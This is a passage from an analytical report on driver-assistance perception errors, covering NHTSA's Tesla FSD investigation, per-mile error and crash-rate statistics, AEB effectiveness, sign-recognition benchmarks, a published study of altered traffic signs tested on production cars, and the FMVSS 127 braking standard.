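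Sina reports that investigators inferred a probable decision error in the cars that stopped before moving off, reasoning that the software must have detected the red light. NHTSA's opening document contains no such conclusion, and a full stop is weak evidence for it. For example, a Tesla might wait at a red light in a lane that goes straight on, then move off when the arrow for the left-turn lane turns green. Its software may have assigned the arrow to the wrong lane, but it may also have lost the red light in the glare of a low sun, or started because the cars alongside did. The full stop is compatible with all of these explanations, and the car might even have stopped for a vehicle in front.

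Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a cause tied to the place, such as the position of the lamps or an error in the map. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but NHTSA does not describe the fix, which could help identify the cause. For example, a corrected map entry would suggest a wrong lane assignment, while better detection of one lamp would suggest a missed light.

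For each incident with an alleged crash, NHTSA has asked for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. It should cover what FSD perceived, whether this was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the driver's display showed and what FSD planned to do. Most of the complaints in the opening document involve no crash, and for these NHTSA asked only for whatever logs, videos and other records exist.

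The answers have come slowly. In January, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand because its keyword search had returned so many unrelated items. After that, it expected to process ten incidents a week. In a memo of 20 March, NHTSA extended the deadline for the timelines in stages to 17 April and accepted a "detailed narrative response" for incidents without the agreed data. A narrative can explain what Tesla believes happened, but the agency has no log to check it against. Tesla can also claim confidentiality for what it submits, which would leave gaps in the public copy.

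Outsiders can learn little about crashes like the one on 6 July 2025, when a 2019 Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic, killing its 82-year-old driver. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report that Tesla had filed under the Standing General Order. In the report, Tesla listed the driver assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and said it held telematics and event recorder data, but it redacted three fields.

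This does not show whether FSD or the simpler Autopilot was on. Autopilot does not stop for signs unless the driver has switched on a separate feature, so the car may have driven through the junction as designed. The order also covers systems that were on at any point in the 30 seconds before a crash, so the driver could have taken over before the crash.

### Do newer kinds of network help?

Tesla has described FSD as an end-to-end network since version 12, which it released widely in 2024. Such a network learns to turn camera images directly into steering, braking and acceleration by imitating human drivers, so it needs no written rule for exit signs. If thousands of drivers in the training data stay at 70 on the motorway as they pass a 40 sign on an exit ramp, the network can learn to do the same from the whole scene, including the behaviour of other cars.

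Imitating human drivers works less well where examples are rare or drivers themselves break the rule. Few clips will show a school speed limit that applies only on certain days, and in some of those the driver will be speeding. Cars waiting alongside at a red light are also an unreliable cue, since they may move off because their lane has a green arrow.

An end-to-end network can also make errors harder to attribute. It may have no separate step that assigns a traffic light to a lane, so there may be no assignment to log. The driver's display could be generated by a different part of the software from the one that drives the car. If so, a red light on the screen would not prove that the driving network had used it.

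Vision-language models, which train on images together with text, should be better at interpreting supplementary plates. A model that can read "Mon–Fri, 7–9 a.m." and compare it with the clock can tell whether the sign currently applies. It may also recognise that a stop sign is part of an advertisement. But working out which lane a sign applies to still takes the kind of geometry in the motorway example, where an error of a few metres changes the answer. The system also has little time, because a car travelling at 70 mph passes a sign 60 metres ahead in less than two seconds.

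Public field data do not yet show whether either approach reduces context errors. The violations continued after version 12 was released, as two of the media reports that NHTSA cites are from May and June 2025. Whether they became rarer depends on the number of incidents per mile under the old and new software. NHTSA has asked for FSD mileage by month and the software version in each incident, which would allow a rough comparison. In March 2026, however, NHTSA agreed that Tesla's answers about its tests and software changes would cover only "FSD (Supervised)". Tesla adopted that name in 2024, after the first version 12 releases, so those answers may contain little about the software that the new network replaced.

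## How often do these errors occur per mile driven?

To calculate an error rate, researchers need a count of errors and the distance over which they were counted. NHTSA and journalists have recorded many errors but seldom the distance driven. The few studies that record distance usually count something other than perception errors, such as driver interventions or crashes.

### Errors, interventions and crashes

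Measuring errors per mile requires comparing what the system detected with what was on the road. This is fairly easy for speed limits, because the dashboard shows the system's reading. For obstacles, an observer can see only how the car behaves.

Interventions are easier to count than perception errors, but drivers also take over because the car plans badly, brakes later than they would like or makes them nervous. They do not take over for errors they fail to notice.

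A crash usually requires a system error, a driver who doesn't correct it and something to hit. But a crash can also happen without a system error, for example when another vehicle hits the car from behind. A lower crash rate may therefore reflect better perception, more attentive drivers or easier roads.

The road affects all three rates. For errors, the relationship is:

errors per mile = encounters per mile × chance of an error in each encounter

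If a car passes a speed limit sign every two miles and misreads one in 50, it makes an error every 100 miles. If it also meets a stopped car in its lane once every 50,000 miles and misses half of them, it makes that error once every 100,000 miles. Missed stopped cars would then be a thousand times rarer per mile than misread signs, even though the system is much worse at detecting stopped cars than at reading signs.

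### Five cars in Los Angeles traffic

AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025) counted how often Level 2 systems performed poorly in heavy traffic. Over five weekdays in October 2024, AAA drove a Ford F-150, a Honda Accord, a Lexus RX, a Mazda CX-30 and a Volkswagen Atlas on the same highways at the same times. The cars covered 1,708 miles at an average of 21 mph. Dealers had calibrated the cars' sensors and updated their software beforehand, so the cars were probably in better condition than most on the road.

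Six drivers rotated through the cars because people differ in how much they tolerate. When a driver thought the system had done something abnormal or unsafe, they pressed a button and dictated a description. Staff later checked each event against video of the road and dashboard.

| Behaviour | Events | Driver intervened | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor response to a vehicle cutting in | 199 | 179 | 8.6 |
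| Poor lane centring | 151 | 110 | 11.3 |
| No restart after a stop | 71 | 71 | 24.1 |
| Lane centring or cruise control switched itself off | 57 | 55 | 30.0 |
| Poor braking for traffic ahead | 43 | 30 | 39.7 |
| Other | 12 | 6 | 142.3 |
| All | 533 | 451 | 3.2 |

These categories describe how the car behaved, but not why. When a car responds badly to a vehicle cutting in, the sensors may have detected the vehicle late, or the software may have detected it in time and braked too gently. AAA mentions that systems misidentified the lead vehicle but doesn't report how many times this happened.

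Some of the interventions probably had little to do with perception. A car that waits for its driver before restarting may be working as designed, and a system that switches off because it cannot find the lane markings has at least detected the problem. Excluding those two categories leaves 325 interventions, or one every 5.3 miles. It is unclear how many of these resulted from perception errors.

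The Lexus had an event every 8 miles, while the Mazda had one every 1.6 miles. The two hands-free systems, in the Lexus and the Ford, had about a third as many events per mile as the other three. The hands-free systems work only on mapped highways, but their maps covered every road in the test, so easier roads do not explain the difference.

Needless slowing apparently falls under "other", so it would have happened at most 12 times, or once every 142 miles. But heavy traffic is a poor setting for studying phantom braking, because there is nearly always a real vehicle ahead to slow down for.

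In an earlier AAA test, which Fortune (2020) reported, five cars had a problem every eight miles over 4,000 miles. At 60 mph, that would be a problem every eight minutes, close to the rate of one event every nine minutes in Los Angeles. Traffic conditions can change a rate per mile a great deal even if the systems stay the same, so the higher rate per mile in Los Angeles doesn't show that the systems have got worse.

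### Test routes and cameras in cars

Trained drivers tested Tesla's FSD on fixed routes in six European cities between June and November 2025. Tesla published the results in *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence supporting its application for European approval. Each traffic light, crossing or other feature on a route counts as a test, and FSD fails if the driver has to intervene to keep the car safe or legal.

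FSD passed 99% of about 233,000 tests and failed 2,267. It failed one in 40 tests at traffic lights and one in 14 at stop signs. If every run covered its full route, the cars drove about 14,200 miles and failed a test about every 6 miles. A single intervention may count as several failures, since a junction can have both a light and a crossing, but Tesla does not count interventions outside the planned tests. It classed none of the failures as safety-critical and does not report how many came from perception errors.

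Naturalistic studies record ordinary people on their own trips. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* recorded 5 minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. It found no statistical relationship between how much drivers used the features and how often these events happened. None of the 71 events was associated with a request from the car for the driver to take over. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (2024) used 47 vehicles from another such study to examine how drivers behave with Level 2 features. Neither study was designed to measure perception errors, and a near-crash is weak evidence of what the sensors detected.

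### How many miles does a claim need?

If errors happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in m miles is e^(−rm). As in the calculation for Tesla's slowdowns, setting this chance to 5% gives the distance needed for 95% confidence:

m ≈ 3 / r

Supporting a claim of fewer than one error per 100,000 miles takes about 300,000 miles of driving without an error. A test car driving 500 miles a day would take 600 days to cover that distance. If one error occurs along the way, the required distance rises to about 474,000 miles.

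Thatcham's test of speed limit displays covered about 4,500 miles. A drive of that length would give very different results for common and rare errors:

| True error rate | Errors expected in 4,500 miles | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 miles | 450 | practically zero |
| 1 per 1,000 miles | 4.5 | 1% |
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 0.45 | 64% |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 0.045 | 96% |

If a car makes 450 errors on a drive of about 4,500 miles, the margin of error on its error rate is about 9% either way. If it makes only four, the true rate could be anything from one per 440 miles to one per 4,100. If it makes none, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below one per 1,500 miles. A drive of this length can measure how often a car misreads speed limits, but it probably can't show how often the car misses a stopped vehicle at night.

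Comparing two versions of the software takes even more driving. Suppose the old version makes one error per 100,000 miles and the new version makes half as many. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a tester would need to drive about 4.7 million miles with each version.

These errors are not fully independent, which makes their rate per mile even harder to estimate. Repeating one route adds miles but few new situations, and a software update can make earlier miles less relevant to the current system.

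A record without crashes can be weak evidence. Tesla's engineering fleet in Europe drove about 994,000 miles on FSD with no collision that Tesla attributes to the system. By the same formula, the rate of such collisions is probably below one per 330,000 miles. At the collision rates Tesla reports for European owners driving by hand, one collision would be expected in 994,000 miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. Tesla's test drivers also drove about 1.95 million miles by hand without a collision, so their skill may explain much of the result.

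### Limits from Tesla's braking records

Tesla's data allow a rough upper limit on how often automatic emergency braking (AEB) activates falsely. In 2025, manually driven Teslas in North America activated AEB 4.67 million times in 25 billion miles, or about once every 5,300 miles. This count includes both real emergencies and false alarms, so if the records are complete, false activations were no more frequent than that.

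With FSD on, automatic emergency braking activated once every 28,000 miles. Tesla treats every activation as a sign of an imminent collision and concludes that FSD gets into fewer dangerous situations. Some of the difference may come from fewer false activations.

If false activations are as frequent with FSD on as off, the lower figure implies that they make up at most about a fifth of the activations in manual driving. That assumption is doubtful, because FSD may keep a longer following distance or slow down before AEB has to. The FSD figures also cover only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, while the manual group seems to include older cars.

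In a separate count of harder slowdowns, Teslas on FSD braked at 3 m/s² or more once every 1,300 highway miles between June and September 2025. This count would include the typical phantom slowdown that owners described to NHTSA, at about 3.35 m/s², but not milder ones. Phantom braking at 3 m/s² or more therefore happened at most once every 1,300 highway miles, and probably less often, since some of the hard braking must have been justified. These cars are also newer than most of those in NHTSA's investigation, so we can infer little from this limit about how often phantom braking happened when the problem was at its worst.

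### AEB prevents about half of rear-end crashes

Errors by AEB matter less if the system prevents many more crashes than it causes. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) combines data from several manufacturers with police reports. MITRE's *PARTS partnering to advance traffic safety* (2025) reports that a PARTS study of 21.2 million crashes in 16 US states found that AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 49%. The reduction was 46% for models from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for models from 2021 to 2023. AEB that detects pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

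In the IIHS study *Convenience or safety system?*, Cicchino (2024) found the same figure for a single model. Nissan Rogues with AEB had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile on motorways than Rogues without it, after adjustment for driver age and sex, state and model year.

These figures include the effect of missed detections, because they count crashes that AEB failed to prevent. But they do not imply that AEB misses half of all obstacles, because in some of those crashes the system may have braked too late or the driver may have switched it off.

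Cicchino counted only crashes in which the Rogue hit the vehicle ahead. The estimate therefore leaves out the main harm from false braking, which is crashes in which a Rogue brakes for nothing and another car hits it from behind. That harm is probably much smaller than the benefit. NHTSA had reports of 47 alleged crashes among about 3 million Hondas, and halving rear-end crashes in a fleet of that size would almost certainly prevent far more.

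Better sensors may increase the benefit. IIHS reports that BMWs with AEB had 13% fewer insurance claims for damage to other people's property, and that those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Cicchino found that the cars with adaptive cruise control also had better AEB, which combined radar with a camera and worked at higher speeds, while the others had radar alone. The data cannot separate the effect of the better AEB from that of the cruise control.

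### Level 2 systems have shown no clear extra benefit

Cicchino also tested whether Level 2 systems prevent crashes that AEB and lane departure prevention do not. On motorways, Rogues with Nissan's Level 2 system had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with AEB alone. The difference was larger, at 43%, on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers seldom use the system. Something other than the system, such as better headlights or more careful buyers, therefore probably explains much of the difference.

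BMWs with a Level 2 system had 11% fewer lane departure crashes on motorways than those with lane departure prevention alone, but the uncertainty range was wide, from 32% fewer to 17% more. The insurance data showed no significant additional reduction from Level 2 for either make.

These results do not prove that Level 2 systems have no benefit. Neither the police data nor the insurance data show whether the system was on. Cicchino cites a study of General Motors cars with Super Cruise, a hands-free system, in which 28% of the cars never used it. Among those that did, nearly half used it for less than 10% of the miles where it was available. Even if a system prevented half of all crashes while it was on, using it for 10% of the miles would reduce total crashes by only about 5%, which such a study would probably miss. The Nissan and BMW systems were also early designs.

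### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla publishes far more crash data than most manufacturers and makes much larger claims. Electrek reports Tesla's main comparison as one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, against one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, an eightfold difference.

The two figures cover different crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counts collisions in which an airbag or a similar restraint deployed. For the US average, Tesla says it used federal estimates of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Two US senators objected in a letter to NHTSA that the towing criterion includes many less severe crashes and that federal data on airbag deployments were available (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). According to Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats*, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla's figures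 were inflated by a factor of three. If that factor applies here, the eightfold difference shrinks to less than threefold.

Vehicle age also favours Tesla, because the average car on North American roads is 12.6 years old and often lacks modern safety features. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Phil Koopman calls Tesla's November 2025 report "marketing puffery" and argues that none of its headline claims stands up to scrutiny.

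Comparing Teslas with other Teslas is fairer. From January to October 2025, Teslas using FSD in North America had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, or 0.20 per million miles. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 0.51 per million. The rate with FSD was 61% lower, but highways have fewer crashes per mile, and they made up 63% of FSD miles compared with 46% of manual miles.

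| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Major collisions per million miles, FSD | Major collisions per million miles, manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63.1% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial road | 10.5% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22.1% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local road | 4.3% | 0.597 | 0.999 |

The manual rates can be recalculated for FSD's mix of roads:

0.631 × 0.213 + 0.105 × 0.459 + 0.221 × 0.760 + 0.043 × 0.999 ≈ 0.39

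Against 0.39, FSD's rate of 0.20 is 49% lower. Road type therefore explains some of the difference but leaves a large gap.

Other differences could explain some of the rest. Tesla acknowledges that it does not control for weather, time of day, traffic or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch FSD off in snow or at an awkward junction, and those miles then count as manual. Unlike Cicchino, Tesla also does not adjust for the driver's age. The cars in the FSD group are also newer on average, because only that group is limited to Hardware 4.

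The senators also criticise Tesla's rule for attributing crashes to FSD. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the previous five seconds, whereas the Standing General Order uses 30 seconds. If a driver took over from a mistaken system six seconds before a crash, Tesla would count the crash as manual driving. Such cases may be uncommon, because six seconds is a long time on the road. The senators also note that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, which would bias the comparison only if it happened more often in one group than the other.

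Even a fair comparison would measure the car and its driver together. In the European cities, Tesla's trained drivers had a failed test about every 6 miles, while owners in North America had a major collision about every 5 million miles. The roads and drivers differed, but these rates suggest that supervised cars can make a great many errors for every serious crash.

Newer figures from Europe are less certain. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 12 collisions in 102 million kilometres of customers' driving with FSD between April and August 2026. Tesla calculates from this that the collision rate was 4.1 times lower than in manual driving. Its figure in July, after 65 million kilometres, was 5.2. Adjusting for highway and other roads reduces the 4.1 to about 3.4, and with only 12 collisions, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 2 to 6.5 around that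 estimate.

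## How well do benchmark and test-track scores predict behaviour on the road?

Rare errors take millions of miles to measure on the road, so researchers and safety organisations mostly use quicker tests. Researchers run perception software on a benchmark, a fixed set of pictures or video labelled by people, and count its mistakes. Regulators and consumer groups drive cars towards dummy vehicles on test tracks. Both methods give repeatable results within days. But the tests leave out much of what a car meets in ordinary driving, and they can make a system look better or worse than it is.

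### Labelling cropped pictures of signs

The best-known test of sign reading is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Each picture shows one sign, cropped from a photograph of a road. The benchmark has 43 types of sign and 39,209 training pictures (*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2025). Software trained on these pictures then labels about 12,600 new ones, and its score is the share it gets right. The best programs passed 99% more than a decade ago.

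A benchmark score of 99.5% means about 63 wrong labels in 12,600 pictures. The three cars that Thatcham drove in Britain got between one in ten and one in four speed limit changes wrong. Cropping the benchmark pictures explains part of the difference, because the software doesn't have to find the sign. According to the same paper, a sign often fills less than 1% of a picture of the whole road. A car also has to read the sign in time and work out whether it applies, which the benchmark doesn't test.

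Accuracy counts every mistake equally, although some are much more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every possible mix-up in the German set from 0 to 2. Reading a 30 sign as 20 gets a 1, while reading it as 50 gets a 2. Reading a 120 sign as 20 also gets a 2, presumably because the car might brake hard on a motorway. Two programs with the same accuracy could therefore pose very different risks.

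A program can also get a high score while failing completely on a rare sign. If one type of sign makes up 0.5% of the pictures, the program can mislabel every example of it and still score 99.5%.

Scores fall when the pictures come from a moving vehicle. The research system in *SignRAG* (2025) looks up similar designs in a database of signs, and a generative model then picks one. It was right about 95% of the time on ideal pictures, but 82% of the time on 181 signs filmed from a vehicle, with cluttered backgrounds, changing light and awkward angles. That drop is clearly larger than the margin of error, which is five or six points either way with so few signs. The correct sign was among the five closest matches in 96% of cases but the closest in only 63%, so most of the difficulty lay in telling similar signs apart.

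### Average precision

A car has to find objects as well as label them. To score this, people draw a box around each real object in a picture, and researchers compare these boxes with the ones the software draws. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them

A detection usually counts as correct if it has the right label and an IoU of at least 50%. Researchers then calculate two ratios:

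precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

False detections lower precision, and missed detections lower recall. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision and reduces recall, which is the same trade-off that manufacturers face with automatic emergency braking (AEB). Average precision (AP), the main metric in this field, combines the results at all thresholds. It is the area under the curve of precision p against recall r:

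AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Suppose a set of pictures contains four signs. The software reports five, and in order of confidence they are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. When it finds the first sign, its precision is 1/1. At the second it is 2/2 and at the third 3/4. It never finds the fourth sign, which counts as zero:

AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 ≈ 69%

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for all object types. For mAP@50, a detection needs an IoU of at least 50% to count as correct. The stricter mAP@50:95 averages the results for ten IoU requirements from 50% to 95%.

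*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results for a sign recognition system that ran on continuous video, using hardware suitable for a vehicle. On rural roads without street lights, the system's mAP@50 was 56.6% and mAP@50:95 was 26.5%.

The stricter figure is so much lower because it penalises small position errors, especially for small objects. If a sign is 20 pixels square in the image and the software's box is 4 pixels too far to one side, the IoU is 67%. For a sign 100 pixels square, the same error leaves an IoU of 92%. A driver wouldn't notice either error if the dashboard showed the right number, though a misplaced box could make it harder to tell which lane a sign belongs to.

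Darkness mainly made it harder for the system to find signs, and the system still labelled the ones it found fairly well. It did much worse on signs with an unusual appearance, labelling only 37% of them correctly. Some of these were familiar signs in an unfamiliar physical form. Others were types the software could not name because they were not among the 41 it had learned.

The system also ran fastest where it was least accurate, partly because it spends no time labelling signs it has missed. In a test of speed alone, missing signs would therefore have improved its score.

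Average precision (AP) has its own limitations as a guide to driving. It gives a stopped car 15 metres away the same weight as one 60 metres away, although only the second detection leaves room to stop from 65 mph. It also averages over confidence thresholds that no manufacturer would choose, so two detectors with the same AP may differ a good deal at the threshold a car uses.

### Artificial fog and real glare

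Researchers can't control the weather, so many benchmarks simulate it. A program adds fog, glare, blur or noise to clear pictures, often at five levels of severity. Researchers run the detector on every version and average the scores. Suppose a detector has an mAP of 60% on clear pictures, and 55%, 48%, 40%, 31% and 21% as the artificial fog thickens. Its average in fog is 39%, or 65% of its score on clear pictures.

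Adding the same artificial fog to every detector's test images makes the comparison fair. The scores are a poor guide to performance on a particular road, where light mist may be far more common than dense fog. Artificial weather also differs physically from real weather. A program can calculate how fog reduces contrast with distance, but real fog also scatters the light from headlamps and leaves droplets on the windscreen. Simple artificial glare is added to a picture that the sensor recorded properly, whereas real sunlight can saturate the sensor and leave no information in the bright area.

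Benchmark scores can also understate how well the software works on the road. The strongest artificial noise may never occur in a working car camera, so a detector that fails on it could still be reliable in traffic.

GLARE, a collection of photographs released in 2023, is meant for testing sign recognition in real sun glare. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that the glare is mostly in the sky and not on the signs, so a high score would not prove that a system can read a sign with the sun directly behind it. Each picture has only one labelled sign, even where several are visible, and the choice of sign changes inconsistently between neighbouring frames. A detector could therefore be penalised for correctly finding an unlabelled sign. In one sequence from a stationary car, the labelled box around the same sign differs in three consecutive frames.

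### Altered signs and four production cars

Benchmark results are mostly for research software, because manufacturers seldom let outsiders test theirs on benchmarks. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study for the 2025 NDSS computer security conference, provides the most direct comparison with cars on sale. It tests whether altered signs that defeat research detectors also defeat production cars.

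In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign so that two 2016 Teslas read it as 85 mph. Tesla had stopped fitting the camera system in those cars years earlier, so the demonstration has little bearing on current cars.

Wang and colleagues tested four borrowed or rented cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They reported their results to the manufacturers and agreed not to reveal which four they tested or how each one did. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both.

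The team reproduced three published methods of altering a sign so that software does not detect it. They had no access to the cars' software, so they developed the alterations using two research detectors, whose mean average precision on ordinary signs was 83% and 87%. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and research detector. They drove towards each sign at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons, and repeated every test three times. They counted an attack as successful if the car was not displaying the sign when the driver needed it.

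| Method | Success on other research detectors, in the original papers | Combinations that succeeded on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The cars displayed every unaltered sign. The alterations failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two. Both successes involved stop signs and the car that recognises both stop and speed limit signs. That car still displayed every altered speed limit sign.

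The research results therefore overestimated the average success rate almost eightfold, and they did not predict which method would work. The method that had done worst against research detectors succeeded fully on one of the four production cars, while the one that had done best failed on all four, although its inventors had reported success against an unnamed production car. Results from one model of car may be of very little use in predicting results on another.

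With only three runs per combination, "100%" is an imprecise estimate, because an attack that worked 37% of the time would succeed in all three runs in 5% of such tests. The low overall rate is more reliable because it is based on 90 runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least 33% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. But that is the market share of the five brands, and a brand may use different cameras and software in different models.

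The study also does not prove that production cars resist altered signs in general. In the 2021 test in Zagreb, simple changes to the symbols prevented most correct readings, although those cars were older and the signs were altered in a different way.

### Signs that cars remember

The attacks may have failed partly because a production car does not rely on single frames alone. Wang and colleagues parked each of four cars, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and then drove past where the sign had been. Three of the cars remembered the sign in every run, displaying a speed limit as they passed its location or keeping a stop sign on the display until they had passed it.

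Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars seem to store a sign's type and position until they have driven past it, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization.

To hide a sign from a car that stores the signs it detects, an alteration has to work during the whole approach, because a clear view of a second or less is enough for the car to store the sign. One brief detection can also be enough for the car to store a false sign.

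Earlier papers usually averaged an attack's success over all frames. The revised metric divides the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the alteration hides the sign with probability f₁ in the first stretch, f₂ in the second and so on, then:

chance that the car never stores the real sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

If instead a pattern makes a false sign appear with probabilities g₁, g₂ and so on:

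chance that the car stores the false sign = 1 − (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × … × (1 − gₘ)

If an alteration hides a sign 90%, 80% and 50% of the time in three successive stretches of a car's approach, the average is 73%, but the chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36%. If a pattern produces a false sign 10%, 20% and 50% of the time in those stretches, the average is 27%, but the chance that the car stores the false sign is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 64%.

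Wang and colleagues applied the revised metric to the three hiding methods, using six research detectors that had not been used to develop the alterations. The average success rate fell from 39% to 13%. One of the papers they revisited proposes both a hiding method and a method that makes false signs appear. Under the revised metric, the success rate was 12% for hiding and 64% for false signs.

Memory cannot fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car that did not memorise signs resisted every attack, and the only car the attacks fooled did memorise them. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the stretches are independent. An alteration that works at 30 metres in a certain light may be more likely to work at 20 metres too, in which case the formula underestimates its success.

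The low speed may have made the cars look more resistant than they are. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, against less than four at 30 mph, so it gets many more chances to store the sign. An alteration that hid the sign in 90% of one-second stretches would hide it for the whole approach only 10% of the time at 5 mph, but 68% of the time at 30 mph.

Spatial memorization also affects ordinary errors. It helps a car that glimpses a sign between two lorries, but it can also preserve a misreading after the sign is out of view. If a car misreads a distant 60 sign as 80 and then reads it correctly from nearby, the speed limit shown to the driver depends on whether the later reading replaces the earlier one. Wang and colleagues leave that question to future work.

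### Braking tests at 25 mph

Track tests cover the whole production car, including its brakes, but can reproduce only a few situations. The Ford Mustang Mach-E did well in three organisations' stopped-vehicle tests. Two Mach-Es later hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph with BlueCruise on. According to the NTSB, the US government's New Car Assessment Program and IIHS tested automatic emergency braking at no more than 25 mph. The government tested the collision warning at up to 45 mph, and Euro NCAP ran its tests at up to 49.7 mph.

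The faster the car is travelling, the farther away the system must recognise the stopped vehicle. The table assumes braking at 1 g without delay, a vehicle 1.8 metres wide and a camera with 20 pixels per degree.

| Speed | Where it applies | Distance needed to stop | Width of the vehicle in the image at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | US government and IIHS tests of the Mach-E | 6 m | 320 pixels |
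| 43 mph | IIHS tests since 2025 | 19 m | 110 pixels |
| 49.7 mph | Euro NCAP tests of the Mach-E | 25 m | 82 pixels |
| 62 mph | New US standard | 39 m | 53 pixels |
| 72 mph | Philadelphia crash | 53 m | 39 pixels |

A car can pass a test at 25 mph by recognising a vehicle that fills a large part of the camera image. At 72 mph, it has to recognise the vehicle when it appears about an eighth as wide. The good results were correct for the speeds tested, but they gave buyers almost no information about how the car would perform on a dark motorway.

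Euro NCAP has since added a test that more closely resembles the Philadelphia crash. In the test, the car ahead changes lane and reveals another vehicle, but the test speed is at most 56 mph and the revealed vehicle is moving. Euro NCAP has not run this test on the Mach-E.

An easy test can lead people to underestimate how much a system will help on the road. The manufacturers' US pledge required very little of AEB, yet AEB has reduced rear-end crashes by about half, probably because many everyday crashes are easier for it to prevent than hitting a stationary car at 70 mph in the dark.

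### The new US standard and its deadline

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in May 2024, will make the requirements for automatic emergency braking (AEB) much stricter. All new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds will have to avoid hitting a moving or stopped vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and 90 mph, AEB must brake, but the standard does not specify by how much. AEB must also brake for pedestrians at speeds up to about 45 mph. The requirements apply in both daylight and darkness.

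In *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), Harris, Cheatum and Brown cite NHTSA's estimate that the standard will save at least 360 lives a year and prevent more than 24,000 injuries.

Some of the benefit should extend to higher speeds. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 62 mph has to start braking 146 feet (45 metres) before a stopped vehicle to avoid it, allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force. If AEB started braking at the same distance at 74 mph, the car would hit the vehicle at about 39 mph. But the standard doesn't require AEB to brake that early at 74 mph, so a car could comply by braking just before impact.

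The standard also includes two tests for false braking. A car must not brake hard for a steel plate on the road or when it drives between two parked cars. These tests cover two plausible triggers, but they cannot measure how often a car brakes without cause, and a car that did so once every 50,000 miles would almost certainly pass.

Most manufacturers must comply by 1 September 2029, and small ones have another year. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed postponing both dates by two years. It has not yet adopted the proposal, so the current dates still apply.

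Manufacturers have opposed the standard from the start. In June 2024 their association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it. That November, NHTSA made small changes and denied the other requests. Harris and colleagues report that the association's president, John Bozzella, said the decision would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers". He probably meant needless braking, which automakers had already warned the standard would increase. The association went to court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

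NHTSA's own tests now partly support the industry. NHTSA reported that, in preliminary results for 2025 models, AEB did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". The two Ford crashes happened in the same conditions, so a track test can reveal this weakness if testers run it at high enough speed and in low light.

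The results do not show that cars built to the standard would brake falsely more often, since manufacturers could meet it with better sensors instead of a lower threshold.

*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the postponement "an unnecessary delay". The group finds it especially puzzling because the same government department is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also brake automatically. But driverless cars often carry far more expensive sensors than ordinary ones, which limits the comparison. The stronger argument against waiting is that a deadline gives manufacturers a reason to pay for better sensors.

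### Why the same software does better or worse on the road

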